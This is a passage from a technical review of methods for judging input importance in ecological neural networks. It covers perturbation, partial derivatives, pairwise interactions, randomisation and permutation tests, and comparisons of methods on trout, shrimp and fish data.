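Later authors credit the perturbation method to Scardi and Harding (1999), in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, who used two small networks to estimate how much organic matter drifting algae produce in Chesapeake Bay. The analyst first calculates the network's mean squared error (MSE) on a set of sites. The next step is to add a random number to one input at each site and leave the other inputs at their observed values. The score is the percentage by which the error rises:

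$$P_i = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_i - \mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $\mathrm{MSE}_i$ is the error after adding noise to input $i$. Because the noise is random, it is sensible to repeat the calculation and average the results. Permutation importance is similar, but it gives each site another site's value of the input instead of adding noise to the site's own value.

Some versions of sensitivity analysis measure the change in the prediction rather than in the error, so they don't require observed outcomes. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index*, a 2023 study of banks, measures this change at several noise levels. It treats the choice of measure and the range of the noise as the crucial issues in the method.

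The range matters a great deal. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between $-r$ and $r$, and the response is close to a straight line over that distance. If $s_i(n)$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to input $i$ at site $n$, and there are $N$ sites, then on average

$$\mathrm{MSE}_i - \mathrm{MSE} \approx \frac{r^2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_i(n)^2$$

The increase is proportional to the square of the range. Franceschini and colleagues (2018) scaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and used noise between −0.3 and 0.3. If all the responses were linear, a range of −0.5 to 0.5 would have made every score about 2.8 times as large without changing their order.

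The order can also change where responses curve. The table gives the average squared change in the prediction at the site in the example network where $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$, which is at the top of the hump. To keep the arithmetic simple, the noise is a shift of fixed size, equally likely to go up or down.

| Size of shift | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
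| 1 | 2.21 | 1.24 | 0.31 |

With small shifts, $x_2$ is the most important input, because the response to $x_1$ is almost level at the top of its hump. Large shifts move $x_1$ down the side of the hump, and it becomes the most important. Both rankings are correct for the size of shift used, so a perturbation score needs to be reported with its noise range.

Applying the same range of noise to every scaled input may also represent very different changes in the field. In *An ecologically constrained procedure for sensitivity analysis of Artificial Neural Networks*, Franceschini, Tancioni and colleagues (2019) predicted the number of fish species at sites in central Italy from 27 variables, and applied noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to inputs scaled from 0 to 1. For the steepness of the riverbed, a scaled value of 1 meant a gradient of 9 per cent, so the noise could change the gradient by up to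 4.5 percentage points. The median site had a gradient of only 0.83 per cent, which the noise could change to anything between −3.7 per cent, an impossible value, and 5.3 per cent.

Steepness raised the error by 101.1 per cent under this scheme, and pH raised it by 57.8 per cent. Franceschini and colleagues then limited each site's values to the range found at otherwise similar sites, to exclude implausible combinations. The increases fell to 17.1 per cent for steepness and 9.3 per cent for pH. pH dropped from among the most important variables to eighth, while the water's conductivity, the area of pools and human disturbance moved up.

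Another drawback of the percentage is that it divides by the original error, so the same absolute increase looks larger in a network that fits well than in one that fits badly. In the Italian study, the original test error was 0.010 on the scaled data, and an increase of 101 per cent took it to about 0.020. For a network with an original error of 0.020, an increase of 0.010 would be only 50 per cent. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare even when the noise range is the same.

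### Slopes from the chain rule

The partial derivative is the slope of the prediction for a vanishingly small change in one input while the others stay fixed. The analyst calculates it at the sites in the data, so there is no need to choose a noise range or set levels for the other inputs. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), a paper on an R package for this method, cites a 1995 article by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek on choosing networks that generalise well, and a 1999 study in which Dimopoulos and colleagues modelled the lead content of grasses in Athens.

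For a network with one hidden layer, the formula takes only a few steps. Let $z_j$ be the total at hidden unit $j$ and $u$ the total at the output:

$$z_j = a_j + \sum_i v_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad u = b + \sum_j w_j\,f(z_j), \qquad \hat{y} = g(u)$$

Now increase $x_i$ by a very small amount. The total $z_j$ changes by $v_{ij}$ times that amount. The signal that leaves the hidden unit changes by $f'(z_j)\,v_{ij}$ times the amount, where $f'$ is the slope of the hidden unit's curve. Multiplying by $w_j$ gives the effect on $u$ through this one hidden unit, and adding up over the hidden units gives the whole effect on $u$. The last step is to multiply by the slope of the output function:

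$$s_i = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i} = g'(u)\sum_j v_{ij}\,f'(z_j)\,w_j$$

The slope of the logistic curve is $f(z)\,(1-f(z))$, and the slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2(z)$. The table of functions in the NeuralSens paper omits the square in the tanh slope, which matters to anyone programming the method by hand. At $z = -0.5$, the correct slope is 0.79, but the printed formula gives 1.46.

In the example network, take the site where $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$. The total at hidden unit A is 2.5, where the slope of tanh is 0.027, and the total at B is −0.5, where it is 0.786. The output is a plain sum, so $g'=1$, and the slope for $x_1$ is

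$$3 \times 0.027 - 3 \times 0.786 = -2.28$$

At $x_1=-0.5$ the totals are swapped, with −0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and the slope is +2.28. The two points lie on opposite sides of the hump in the profile table.

### How slopes relate to the connection-weight score

The formula for the slope looks very much like the one for the connection-weight score. If $g'(u)$ and every $f'(z_j)$ equal 1, it becomes

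$$s_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\,w_j = C_i$$

So the score is the slope the network would have if every hidden unit passed on changes in its total without shrinking them. With tanh units and a plain sum as the output, this happens when all the totals are zero. In the example, one such point is where all three inputs are 0.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight score | 0 | 2 | −1 |
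| Slope at (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Slope at (−0.5, 1, 0) | 2.28 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Slope at (0.5, 1, 0) | −2.28 | 0.81 | −0.79 |

The score matches the slopes at the first point but is badly wrong for $x_1$ at the other two. It describes a network exactly at every site only when the hidden units are linear with a slope of 1. The slope of a logistic unit is at most 0.25. If all the hidden units are near that maximum, the score is about four times the slope before the output function, but it still ranks the inputs correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when some hidden units are on steep parts of their curves and others are on flat parts.

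The enzyme network from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. In the middle of the data, its dominant hidden unit has a total of 5.0. The slope of a logistic curve there is 0.0066, so the enzyme ratio's path weight of 29.2 adds only 0.19 to the slope of the output total. If the unit uses tanh, the path adds about 0.005. At the lower end of the unit's range, where the total is 1.2, the path adds 5.2 with a logistic unit. The ratio may well be important in part of the data, but a single score of 28.0 cannot show where.

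Mak and Blanning's score, which multiplies each path weight by the average slope of its hidden unit, is also a sensitivity measure. When the output is a plain sum, the score before rescaling is exactly the average of $s_i$ over the training data.

### Summarising slopes over a data set

A slope for every input at every site is a lot of numbers. With 232 stretches of river and eight inputs, the Pyrenean study would have produced 1,856 of them. Pizarroso and colleagues summarise each input by the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square of its slopes:

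$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_i(n), \qquad \mathrm{SD}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(s_i(n)-\bar{s}_i\big)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_i(n)^2}$$

They interpret the mean and the standard deviation together:

- If both are near zero, the prediction does not depend on the input.
- If the mean differs from zero and the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear.
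- If the standard deviation differs clearly from zero, the relationship is nonlinear, whatever the mean.

The root mean square of the slopes measures importance, because positive and negative slopes can't cancel once they are squared. It combines the mean and standard deviation in one number but adds no information beyond them, since $\mathrm{RMS}_i^2 = \bar{s}_i^2 + \mathrm{SD}_i^2$. It also determines the perturbation score when the noise is small, so the two methods should then rank inputs in much the same way.

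Suppose the example network has four sites, with $x_1$ at −0.5 or 0.5, $x_2$ at −1 or 1, and $x_3$ always 0.

| | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| $x_2$ | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| $x_3$ | −0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The mean slope of $x_1$ and its connection-weight score are both zero, although the other two columns show that $x_1$ has a strong effect. Similarly, a simulated example in the NeuralSens paper includes a squared input whose mean slope is close to zero. Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network on real data to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid. Its slope for temperature was negative on cold days, when people heat their homes, and positive on hot days, when they use air conditioning. Ecologists can expect a similar change of sign for any species that does best at intermediate values of an input. For the Pyrenean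 trout, whose predicted density peaks between 600 and 1,000 metres, the slope for altitude would be positive below the peak and negative above it.

The second rule can wrongly identify a straight-line relationship when a survey has left a gap in the data. The slope for $x_2$ is 0.81 at all four sites, so by this rule the prediction depends on $x_2$ in a straight line, but the slope is 2 where all inputs are 0, in the middle of the data. Four sites are very few, but larger surveys can leave gaps too. There is also no agreed limit below which a standard deviation counts as "near zero", and Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that setting one is difficult.

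A large standard deviation in an input's slopes can come from either a curved response or an interaction. If the prediction were $x_1 x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ would be a straight line at any fixed value of $x_2$, but its slope would equal $x_2$ and would vary from site to site. Plotting the slopes of one input against its own values and against the values of the other inputs usually makes the difference clearer. The manual for a later version of the package, Portela González, Muñoz San Roque and Pizarroso Gonzalo's *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks*, defines the importance of an input as the whole distribution of its slopes.

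Even the first rule can fail. For example, a network with the single input $x$ might compute $\hat{y}=\tanh(10x)$, with half the sites at $x=-1$ and half at $x=1$. The prediction is practically −1 at the first group and 1 at the second, so $x$ determines it completely. But the slope at every site is less than one ten-millionth, so the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the slopes are all almost zero. A profile curve would show the step between the two groups.

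This is a risk for inputs that mark the presence or absence of something, such as the barriers downstream of the Italian sites, which are coded as 0 or 1. The presence of a barrier cannot change by a very small amount, so it makes more sense to calculate the prediction at each site with the input set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and to record the difference.

Slopes, like weights, depend on units, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise scaling the inputs before the analysis. If the slopes have already been computed in the original units, multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input gives the approximate effect of a typical difference between sites.

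Profiles and slopes are useful together because profiles show the effect of large changes at a few chosen settings, while slopes show the effect of tiny changes at the actual sites. Pizarroso and colleagues compared them on a network that predicts air pollution in the suburbs of Boston from three variables. They found that the profile curves, drawn for six clusters, revealed more about the model, although it was hard to tell how the other inputs influenced each curve. The slopes showed that access to major roads had the largest effect, which was difficult to see from the curves.

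### PaD2 and pairs of inputs

All these methods change one input at a time, so the analyst has to infer interactions from differences between curves or between slopes. *Two-way interaction of input variables in the sensitivity analysis of neural network* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2006) extends the partial derivative method, PaD, to deal with interactions directly. The extension, PaD2, calculates the contribution of every pair of inputs and uses a three-dimensional surface to show how that contribution varies.

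Gevrey and colleagues first tried PaD2 on artificial data in which each contribution had a known size and sign, and report that the results were as expected. They then applied it to a network predicting the density of brown trout redds, the nests that trout dig in gravel, from ten habitat variables. The three most important pairs all included the area of suitable spawning gravel, combined with either water gradient, bottom velocity or surface velocity. They consider the surfaces ecologically realistic and report that PaD2 brought out contributions that PaD had not clearly separated.

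The result for trout is plausible, since the fish need both gravel to dig in and water flowing through it. But gravel belongs to all three pairs, and a variable with a strong effect of its own could produce the same ranking. The mathematics of interactions helps to explain why. At a given site, the interaction between inputs $i$ and $k$ is the rate at which the slope for one changes as the other increases. When the output is a plain sum, applying the chain rule a second time gives

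$$\frac{\partial^2 \hat{y}}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k} = \sum_j v_{ij}\,v_{kj}\,f''(z_j)\,w_j$$

where $f''$ is the rate at which the slope of the hidden unit's curve changes. Every term contains the weights of both inputs. An input with large weights will therefore tend to have large values in all its pairs. Before concluding that gravel has a special relationship with water flow, one would want to see how its pairs with the other six variables, such as the width of the stream, compare.

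Whether a term is zero does not depend on the signs of the two weights, so Kingston and colleagues' rule for diagrams misses some interactions.

In the example network, when $x_1=0.5$ and the other inputs are 0, the slope for $x_1$ is zero. The second derivative for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −1.96, however, so increasing $x_1$ will lower the prediction once $x_2$ rises above 0. At $x_1=-0.5$, the second derivative is +1.96. These two values average to zero, so a summary of interactions over many sites also has to use squares or absolute values to avoid the cancellation that affects the mean slope.

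The ten variables in the redd network form 45 pairs, and the 27 in the Italian study would form 351, each with its own surface to inspect. Franceschini and colleagues analysed one variable at a time for this reason, and consider analysing interactions practical only with very few inputs.

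## Randomisation tests of weights and variables

A trained network gives every input some influence, including inputs unrelated to the response. Field data always contain coincidences, and a flexible network will fit some of them. An ecologist therefore needs to know how large a weight could arise by chance. In 2002 Olden and Jackson proposed testing this by shuffling the response variable, retraining the network and comparing the new weights with the original ones.

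### The response randomisation test

In the Pyrenean trout study, for example, an analyst would keep the eight inputs for each stretch of river together and randomly reassign the observed trout densities among the stretches. This preserves the correlations among the inputs but makes any relation between density and habitat accidental. Training a network on the shuffled data then shows what weights can arise by chance alone.

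Özesmi and colleagues and Kingston and colleagues both describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Train a network on the real data. Record the path weight for each input and hidden unit, and the connection-weight score of each input.
2. Shuffle the response values among the sites.
3. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled data and record the same numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. This gives each number a null distribution, the range of values to expect by chance.
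5. Compare each number from the real data with its null distribution to get a p-value.

If $k$ of $B$ shuffled networks give a value at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If 19 of 999 shuffled networks reach the real value, $p$ is $(19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02$. The added ones count the real data as one of the possible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, $p$ can't be lower than 0.001.

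Olden and Jackson start each shuffled network from the same initial weights as the original, which removes one source of random variation. Kingston and colleagues use random initial weights in their version of the test and do not mention reusing them. They warn that the test depends on training coming close to the best possible weights, because a network stuck in a poorer solution has different weights.

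The analyst also has to treat the shuffled data exactly like the real data. Someone who trains ten networks on the real data and keeps the best should do the same after every shuffle. Otherwise the test compares the best of ten attempts to find a pattern in the real data with a single attempt on each shuffled dataset.

### The null hypothesis

For independent sites, the null hypothesis is that the response has the same distribution whatever the values of the inputs:

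$$H_0:\; P(Y \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) = P(Y)$$

If the null hypothesis is true, every assignment of the observed responses to the sites was equally likely, including the real one. The hypothesis concerns all the inputs together, because shuffling the responses breaks their link with every input. So a small p-value for altitude is evidence that trout density is related to at least one of the eight inputs. It does not show whether altitude adds anything to the other seven, which is usually what an ecologist wants to know.

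The difference can make the test too strict for a single input. In the simplest case, a network with no hidden layer, the model is a linear regression, and a coefficient's standard error depends on how much variation in the response the inputs leave unexplained. After shuffling, the inputs leave nearly all of it unexplained. If the real model has an $R^2$ of 0.75, the null distribution is therefore twice as wide as it should be for testing one input given the others. A coefficient three standard errors from zero would normally have a p-value of about 0.003, but in this test its p-value would be about 0.13.

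The test can also be too lenient. Suppose trout density depends only on water temperature, and altitude has a correlation of −0.8 with temperature. If training starts from weights of zero, the first step gives altitude a weight 80 per cent as large as temperature's, because each weight moves in proportion to its input's correlation with the error. Further training would bring altitude's weight back towards zero, but early stopping can leave part of it. Networks trained on shuffled data don't gain weight from this correlation, so altitude may look significant.

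Early stopping can even bias the test in favour of an input that is unrelated to everything else. On shuffled data, the error on the held-back sites tends to rise almost at once, so training ends while the weights are still small. Training on the real data lasts longer, which gives the weights on the unrelated input more time to grow.

### Signs and hidden units

The p-value is only as informative as the statistic being tested. In the three-input example network, $x_1$ has path weights of 3 and −3, so its connection-weight score is zero. Every shuffled network will have a score at least as far from zero, so the p-value for $x_1$ is 1, even though the network uses $x_1$ heavily.

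Testing the two path weights separately avoids the cancellation, but the labels of hidden units are arbitrary. Swapping A and B changes no prediction, yet it changes the path weight from $x_1$ through A from 3 to −3. Hidden unit A in a shuffled network need not correspond to A in the original, even if both networks started from the same weights, because training on different responses changes the weights differently. With random starting weights, this does not create extra false positives under the null hypothesis, since the labels are equally arbitrary in every network. But a finding that altitude acts through hidden unit A applies to only one trained network. One alternative is to compare the input's largest absolute path weight in the original network with its largest absolute path weight in each shuffled network.

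Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, object that the test relies on Garson's score, which is not necessarily identifiable, so networks with identical predictions can have different scores. Swapping hidden units does not change Garson's score or the connection-weight score, since both sum over all hidden units. Redundant hidden units are a more serious problem. If a unit's weight to the output is close to zero, its incoming weights hardly affect the predictions and can take almost any value, but they still affect relevance and the version of Garson's algorithm in which the output weight cancels. Networks trained on shuffled responses may well contain such units, because the data contain no real pattern to learn. The connection-weight score is less vulnerable because it includes the output weight.

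A signed score also needs a two-sided test. Kingston and colleagues call an input significant if its score is greater than 95 per cent of the shuffled scores. Taken literally, this rule could never detect a negative effect. Their trial on simulated data kept two inputs with negative scores, so they presumably compared absolute values.

Relevances and Garson's percentages can't be negative, so it makes sense to test them only for unusually high values. But they add up to 100, so with eight inputs the average share is 12.5 per cent in every network, real or shuffled. If temperature has 60 per cent in the real network, the other seven inputs average only 5.7 per cent, and few of them are likely to pass the test even if they have real effects.

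### Many tests at once

A network with 10 inputs and 4 hidden units has 40 path weights. If the response is unrelated to all the inputs, about two of the weights will still be significant at the 5 per cent level. The chance of at least one false positive would be 87 per cent if the 40 tests were independent. The tests are dependent because all the paths through a hidden unit share its output weight, but this does not change the expected number of false positives.

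The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00125 here. With 999 shuffles, a path weight is then significant only if no shuffled network produces one as extreme. The Pyrenean network has 64 path weights, so its threshold would be about 0.0008, and the analyst would need at least 1,279 shuffles for any path weight to be significant.

If the inputs are on a common scale, a less conservative correction is to record only the largest absolute path weight in each shuffled network, then compare the absolute value of every real path weight with the 95th percentile of these maxima. If no input matters, the chance of even one false positive is 5 per cent. The method also automatically allows for dependence between the tests.

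Repeated pruning makes false positives harder to see. Kingston and colleagues remove the inputs and hidden units that fail the test, retrain the network and test again until everything left is significant. If ten useless inputs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass the first round in about 40 per cent of data sets. It is then likely to pass again, because the same chance pattern is still in the data. A valid p-value would require repeating the whole pruning procedure on every shuffled data set, or testing the remaining inputs on new sites.

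### Removing lines from a diagram

Özesmi and colleagues recommend using the test to simplify neural interpretation diagrams. If a path weight is not significant, the analyst deletes the line from that input to that hidden unit. The line from the hidden unit to the output stays as long as another path through the unit is significant. A network with 10 inputs and 4 hidden units has 44 lines in its diagram. If 12 paths through three of the hidden units are significant, 15 lines remain.

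The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it may not describe a network that makes the same predictions. Suppose that in the example network both paths from $x_2$, with weights of only 1, fail the test. Setting them to zero gives

$$\hat{y} = \tanh(3x_1) + \tanh(-3x_1 - x_3)$$

When $x_3$ is 0, this is zero for every value of $x_1$. The two thickest lines are still in the diagram, but the hump in the response to $x_1$ has disappeared because it depended on $x_2$. A weight can also fail the test because there are too few sites to detect a real effect. It is therefore safer either to remove lines only from the drawing, or to retrain the smaller network and check how well it predicts sites outside the training data.

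### When sites are not interchangeable

Shuffling treats the sites as interchangeable, but neighbouring sites often have similar numbers of animals for reasons unrelated to the inputs. Warren, Kass and Economo point out in *Randomization analyses in niche and distribution modeling* that any process present in the real data but removed by randomisation can produce a significant result. Spatial clustering and uneven sampling are two such processes.

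The effect could be large in the Pyrenean study, because its 232 stretches came from only 51 sites. In the most extreme case, where all the stretches at a site had the same trout density and the same altitude, the data would contain only 51 separate observations, but shuffling the stretches individually would treat them as 232. If the effect is linear and the stretches are evenly divided among the sites, the null distribution for altitude would then be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{232/51} \approx 2.1$. A test at the 5 per cent level would find an effect about 36 per cent of the time when there was none. Real stretches within a site are not identical, so the true figure would be lower.

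If every site has the same number of stretches, the analyst can keep each site's densities together and shuffle these sets between sites. This suits tests of altitude. Depth varies within a site, so the analyst can instead shuffle densities only within each site, which preserves the differences between sites.

Maps of where a species occurs need other solutions. Warren and colleagues describe a method by Nunes and Pearson that rotates and moves the whole pattern of occurrence points, preserving the distances between them. They also cite a 2008 study by Beale and colleagues in which most distribution models did no better than random data with the same degree of clustering. But they caution against removing every effect of clustering, since a species may be clustered only because its habitat is.

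### Shuffling one input without retraining

Permutation importance avoids retraining altogether, because the analyst shuffles one input and runs the fitted network again. With $K$ shuffles, the score is

$$\mathrm{PI}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{MSE}_{i,k} - \mathrm{MSE}$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{i,k}$ is the error after shuffle $k$ of input $i$. If the response to the input is a straight line with slope $\beta$, and the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the input, the expected rise is $2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$. Shuffling therefore has the same effect as adding noise with twice the variance of the input. Unlike in the perturbation method, the analyst doesn't have to choose a noise range, and every value is one that occurs in the data. As with profiles, the combinations of values may still be unrealistic.

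Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) gave ecologists a closely related method for neural networks, called holdback input randomisation. It randomises the inputs one at a time, using data held back from training, to find how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture.

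Kemp and colleagues tested the method by applying it repeatedly to trained networks, using simulated data with known linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (collinear inputs carry overlapping information). It ranked the inputs correctly on all the data sets and did as well as or better than the connection-weight score. This is good evidence for the rankings on those data, but a correct ranking does not show that the sizes of the scores are right. The result also does not guarantee that the method will work on other collinear data, as the example with a duplicated input by Ewald and colleagues shows.

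Permutation importance can miss an effect that slopes reveal. The table uses the four sites from the example network in the previous section, with $x_1$ at −0.5 or 0.5, $x_2$ at −1 or 1, and $x_3$ always 0. The last column adds two sites with $x_1$ at 0. We assume the observed responses equal the predictions.

| | Root mean square slope, four sites | Permutation importance, four sites | Permutation importance, six sites |
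|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.28 | 0 | 0.44 |
| $x_2$ | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.91 |
| $x_3$ | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

With four sites, shuffling $x_1$ only swaps two values at the same height on opposite sides of the hump, so the error doesn't change. Adding sites at the top of the hump makes the effect of $x_1$ visible. The score for $x_3$ is zero because $x_3$ never varies in the data, although the network would respond if it did.

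An analyst can also calculate a p-value by comparing the original error with the errors after many shuffles. A low value means that this network predicts these sites better with the input's real values than with shuffled ones. It does not show whether a network trained without the input would predict worse.

### Shuffling one input and retraining

Mandel and Barnett, in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, shuffle one input and retrain the network each time. Their test statistic is the mean of the squared slopes for that input, so it doesn't depend on how the hidden units are numbered. Because the other inputs keep their relation to the response, the test comes closer to testing what one input adds.

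However, shuffling an input also breaks its correlation with the other inputs. In simulated data with 500 observations and eight inputs, Mandel and Barnett tested one input that had no effect on the outcome. When the inputs were independent, the test found an effect in 5 per cent of 300 simulations, as expected at the 5 per cent level. The rate rose to 9 per cent when the correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and to 32 per cent when they averaged 0.60. In the real network, an input correlated with others can pick up part of their effect. Shuffling prevents this, so the null distribution is too narrow. Mandel and Barnett recommend the test only when the inputs are nearly independent, which is rarely true of habitat variables.

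Their separate test for nonlinear effects suggests a remedy. It starts by fitting an additive model, which sums a straight line for the tested input and a separate smooth curve for each of the other inputs. The analyst then shuffles the model's residuals (the differences between observed and fitted values), adds them back to the fitted values and trains the network on the result. This keeps the correlations between the inputs, along with the fitted effects of the other inputs. To test whether an input has any effect at all, one could leave it out of the additive model. However, an additive model contains no interactions unless the analyst specifies them.

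### White and Racine's test of slopes

White and Racine took a different approach in *Statistical inference, the bootstrap, and neural-network modeling* (2001). They resample the observations instead of shuffling a variable, and can test one input or a group. Palma and Sartoris (2016), in *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, set out the calculation. The null hypothesis is that the slope for every input in the chosen group is zero everywhere, and the test statistic adds up the squared slopes over all $N$ observations:

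$$T = \sum_{n=1}^{N} m(n,\hat{w}), \qquad m(n,\hat{w}) = \sum_{i \in \text{group}} s_i(n)^2$$

Here $\hat{w}$ stands for all the fitted weights. To find out how large $T$ could be by chance, the analyst uses the bootstrap, drawing $N$ observations at random from the data with replacement and retraining the network on them. Training starts from $\hat{w}$ and gives new weights $\hat{w}^*$. Palma and Sartoris repeat this 1,000 times.

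The resampled data still contain any real effect, so their slopes can't serve directly as a null distribution. White and Racine correct for this by subtracting the original statistic and the part of the change that is proportional to the change in the weights:

$$T^* = \sum_n \Big[m(n,\hat{w}^*) - m(n,\hat{w}) - \nabla m(n,\hat{w})^{\top}(\hat{w}^*-\hat{w})\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla m$ is the list of slopes of $m$ with respect to the weights. The formula is easier to understand for a linear regression with one input and slope $b$, where $m = b^2$:

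$$T^* = N\big[b^{*2} - b^2 - 2b(b^*-b)\big] = N(b^*-b)^2$$

The effect is gone and only the squared sampling error remains, so the test compares the squared slope with its own sampling error, much as an ordinary t-test does.

This is closer than the response randomisation test to what ecologists usually want to know. Each observation keeps its real combination of inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs, and the hypothesis concerns particular inputs with the others still in the model. Starting each retraining from the fitted weights also tends to keep the hidden units in their original roles, which matters because the formula subtracts one set of weights from another. But resampling sites individually still assumes that the sites are independent.

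*Statistical inference, the bootstrap, and neural-network modeling* reports reasonable rates of false positives and detection in a small simulation. White and Racine also found that past exchange rates helped predict future ones, although the relations changed over time.

Palma and Sartoris applied the test to 179 monthly values of the Brazilian exchange rate. With only the previous month's change as input, the statistic was 99.9, just below the 5 per cent critical value of 104.3 ($p = 0.053$). With the changes from the previous ten months, it was 65.8, above the critical value of 41.0 ($p = 0.036$). They concluded that traders could make unusual profits, but the test used the same data that had trained the networks. Before testing, they had tried up to ten past months, up to ten hidden units and ten sets of starting weights, and the p-values do not account for this search.

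Much of the theory behind tests of this kind also requires that training find the best possible weights, which Mandel and Barnett note may be hard to achieve or impossible to verify. Restarting from the fitted weights also leaves out differences between separately trained networks.

Horel and Giesecke also use the average squared slope, but they derive its null distribution mathematically, so their test needs no retraining. They treat the network as an estimate of an unknown response function rather than as a set of weights, which removes the problem of identifiability. The theory applies to networks with one hidden layer, and the number of hidden units has to grow with the sample. It also assumes a large sample, and the estimates improve slowly as the sample grows. By their formula, with eight inputs, increasing the number of sites from 232 to 23,200 would reduce the network's estimation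 error by a factor of only about 2.9, whereas the standard error of an ordinary regression coefficient would shrink by a factor of 10.

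## Comparisons on field data, where the true importance is unknown

Different methods often rank the inputs of the same network differently, so ecologists needed to know which ones to trust. Their first comparisons used field data, which have the noise and overlap of a real survey. But nobody knows how much each habitat variable really matters to the animals, so these comparisons couldn't show which ranking was correct.

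### Seven methods on trout nests

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), compared seven methods on data about the density of brown trout redds. Four were partial derivatives, profiles, perturbation and a simplified score from the connection weights. The other three were stepwise methods, which judge an input by how much the error changes when it enters or leaves the model:

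- The classical version adds or removes one input at a time. As Pizarroso and colleagues describe it, this means rebuilding the network at every step.
- The first improved version deletes an input and its weights from a network that is already trained.
- The second improved version keeps the input but fixes it at its mean.

Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results, followed by profiles, which show the shape of each response. The perturbation and weights methods ranked the inputs well but were not stable. The two improved stepwise methods gave identical results and did not show the inputs' contributions clearly enough. The classical stepwise methods gave the poorest results.

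These verdicts depend on how complete and stable the results are and how clearly they separate strong inputs from weak ones. A method could meet all three criteria and still be wrong, which is why Olden and colleagues turned to simulated data the following year. The completeness criterion also favours partial derivatives, because they give a size and a sign at every site, whereas a weight score gives one number per input.

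The two improved stepwise methods may have given identical results because the inputs had a mean of zero. An input reaches a hidden unit only through the product $v_{ij}x_i$, so deleting the weight has the same effect as setting the input to zero. If zero is also the mean, the two methods are the same calculation, and their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

The classical version probably did badly because retraining lets the other inputs compensate. Suppose a model predicts $\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2$, both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction errors are unrelated to the inputs. The table shows how much the mean squared error rises for three ways of removing $x_1$.

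| | Inputs uncorrelated | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $x_1$ and retrain | 1 | 0.19 |
| Fix $x_1$ at its mean | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |

With a correlation of $\rho$, retraining reduces the loss to $1-\rho^2$, or 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$, because $x_2$ takes over most of what $x_1$ contributed. Networks that start from different random weights can easily differ by more than this, so the effect may be undetectable. When inputs are added one at a time, the first of the pair lowers the error by 3.61 and the second by only 0.19, although the full model uses them equally.

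So the classical method is poor at describing what a given network uses, but it is a sensible way to find out whether a survey needs to measure $x_1$, since 0.19 is the actual loss in performance when $x_1$ is left out. Gevrey and colleagues' low opinion of the method is fair only if the aim is to describe the network.

### What agreement between methods can show

When the true importance of variables is unknown, agreement between methods is the closest thing to a check. Goethals, De Pauw and colleagues (2004), in *Application of artificial neural network models to analyse the relationships*, compared methods on networks that predict the abundance of a freshwater shrimp, *Gammarus pulex*, from 24 environmental variables. The data were 179 samples from the Zwalm river basin in Belgium. Partial derivatives, weights, perturbation and profiles ranked the variables similarly, but partial derivatives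 separated the major variables from the minor ones more sharply. Ammonium ranked first, well ahead of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic matter in the water, which ranked second.

This agreement makes it unlikely that ammonium's rank is an artefact of one formula. It is much weaker evidence about the shrimp themselves, because all four methods were applied to the same kind of network fitted to the same samples. If the networks had learned a coincidence in those samples, it would have shown up in the results of all four methods.

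The methods also agree partly for mathematical reasons. When the hidden units respond almost linearly and all the paths from each input have the same sign, an input with large path weights also has steep slopes, tall profile curves and a large perturbation score. The similar rankings therefore suggest that the shrimp networks contained few strong interactions or reversals. Disagreement can be more informative, as in the three-input example network, where the conflicting scores for $x_1$ would lead an analyst to its interaction with $x_2$.

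Goethals and colleagues also removed variables gradually, and the ranking of the remaining ones changed in only a few cases. This is somewhat better evidence, since a ranking that depended heavily on how importance was divided among overlapping variables would probably have changed more often.

### Do high-scoring inputs predict better than random ones?

In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology* (2006), Watts and Worner devised a way to test a ranking of inputs without knowing their true importance. If the scores reflect importance, a network trained on the highest-scoring inputs should perform better than one trained on the same number of inputs picked at random.

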